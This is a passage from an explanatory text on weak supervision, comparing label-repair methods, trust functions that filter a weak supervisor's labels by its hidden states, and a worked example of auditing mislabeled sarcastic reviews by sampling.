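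The table shows the accuracy of the combined labels before and after repair.

| Label model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel MeTaL | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Three-function method | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.5% | 69.0% |

Repair most improved the label models that had been less accurate than a majority vote, and afterward all four label models were about equally accurate. Most of the benefit therefore came from undoing the damage from bad weights rather than from adding correct votes. Direct labeling by GPT-4o was more accurate than the repaired functions on six of seven datasets, but it cost $254 in total.

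RuleCleaner uses 20 to 150 labeled examples, but half of them must be known mistakes, so finding them requires labeling more. If the label model is 80% accurate, finding 75 mistakes requires labeling about 375 randomly chosen examples. The method can repair a blind spot that a word or other simple test identifies, but not one that is missing from the labeled set, and it will work poorly on sarcasm that has no consistent vocabulary.

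### Learning when to trust a supervisor

A trained supervisor has no rule to rewrite, but its labels can still be filtered. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network to predict whether a weak supervisor's answer is correct. The network's input is the supervisor's hidden state, the internal numbers the supervisor has computed by the last word of its answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, which can come from a different dataset. The researchers then use it to score the supervisor's answers to new questions and train the student only on the highest-scoring ones.

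The table gives accuracy in percent. "Random labels" means the same number of the supervisor's answers, chosen at random rather than by trust, and "true labels" means the same number of correct answers.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Random labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
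| Multiple-choice questions | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Trusted labels usually came close to true labels, but with the OLMo2 models on chess they fell 13 points short. With Qwen3 they beat true labels, mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. Replacing the supervisor's moves on those puzzles with the official answers barely changed the student's score, which was 43.6%.

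In principle, a trust function can catch errors that the supervisor makes with confidence, because it learns from known right and wrong answers and can pick up internal signs of a mistake. In the last row of the table, selecting by trust gave 44.1%, compared with 37.5% for selecting by the supervisor's own confidence.

The trust function will probably miss a confident error if the supervisor represents that example the same way it represents ones it gets right. For instance, a supervisor that mistakes sarcastic complaints for praise may have similar hidden states for sarcasm and real praise. The trust function could separate them only if the hidden states differ and the labeled questions include sarcasm. Its scores also became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

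The filter also tended to choose easier chess puzzles. Like retraining on confident examples, it adds no correct labels for the examples it rejects.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe how to choose a cutoff using a small labeled set from the new task. For each cutoff, they compute an upper bound on the error rate by taking the share of wrong labels among the *n* labeled examples that pass the cutoff and adding a margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2*n*)), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. They choose the lowest cutoff whose bound is under a set limit. In their example, they kept 16.1% of the labels with a limit of 10%.

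With δ = 5%, a 10% limit requires at least 150 labeled examples above the cutoff, even if none of them is wrong. The limit applies only to the average error rate, so a group that makes up 5% of the kept labels could be entirely wrong without the average exceeding 10%.

### A worked audit

Suppose a project has 1,000 labeled reviews, and the labels are wrong on all 50 sarcastic complaints. If someone checks *n* randomly chosen reviews by hand, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 is about 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or slightly higher if no review is checked twice. One wrong label could look like an accident, so the table also gives the chance of finding at least three.

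| Reviews checked | Expected number of sarcastic complaints | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 88% |

Unrelated errors make the pattern harder to see. If 10% of the remaining labels are also wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about 14 or 15 wrong labels, of which five are sarcastic complaints.

A sample of the labels that the label model is least sure about would probably miss the error on the forty-minute-wait review, because the label model gives that review a 95% probability of being positive. Comparing the labels with the end model's predictions also misses the error if the end model has copied it.

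Checking a suspected subgroup finds errors faster than random sampling. Suppose the first 20 checks turn up the forty-minute-wait review. Service and General both wrongly voted positive on it, so the auditor searches for other reviews on which both voted positive and which mention waiting, cold food or the bill. If the search finds 100 reviews, including 40 of the 50 sarcastic complaints, checking ten of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one more sarcastic complaint and finds four on average. Finding four by random sampling takes about 80 checks.

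Searching a suspected group helps only if the suspicion is right, so it makes sense to keep some random checks. With 60 checks, the auditor could use 40 on random reviews and 20 on the suspected group. The 40 random checks would still have an 87% chance of finding a different blind spot of the same size, compared with 95% for 60 random checks. The auditor also needs to estimate the suspected group's error rate separately, because counting those 20 reviews equally with the others would overstate how many of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

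*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) automates part of this search. A person confirms whether examples belong to a suspected group of errors, and the method uses the answers to choose which examples to ask about next. On a task of detecting toxic comments, it found such groups with as few as 2% of the possible confirmations. But it assumes every example already has a true label, so here it could only group errors among reviews someone has already checked.

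After a repair, the auditor needs new labels to test it, because the repaired functions already fit the labels that guided the repair. Twenty more reviews from the suspected group are enough to show whether the repair had any effect. If it had none, the chance that the functions would label all 20 correctly is about 0.6²⁰, or one in 27,000.
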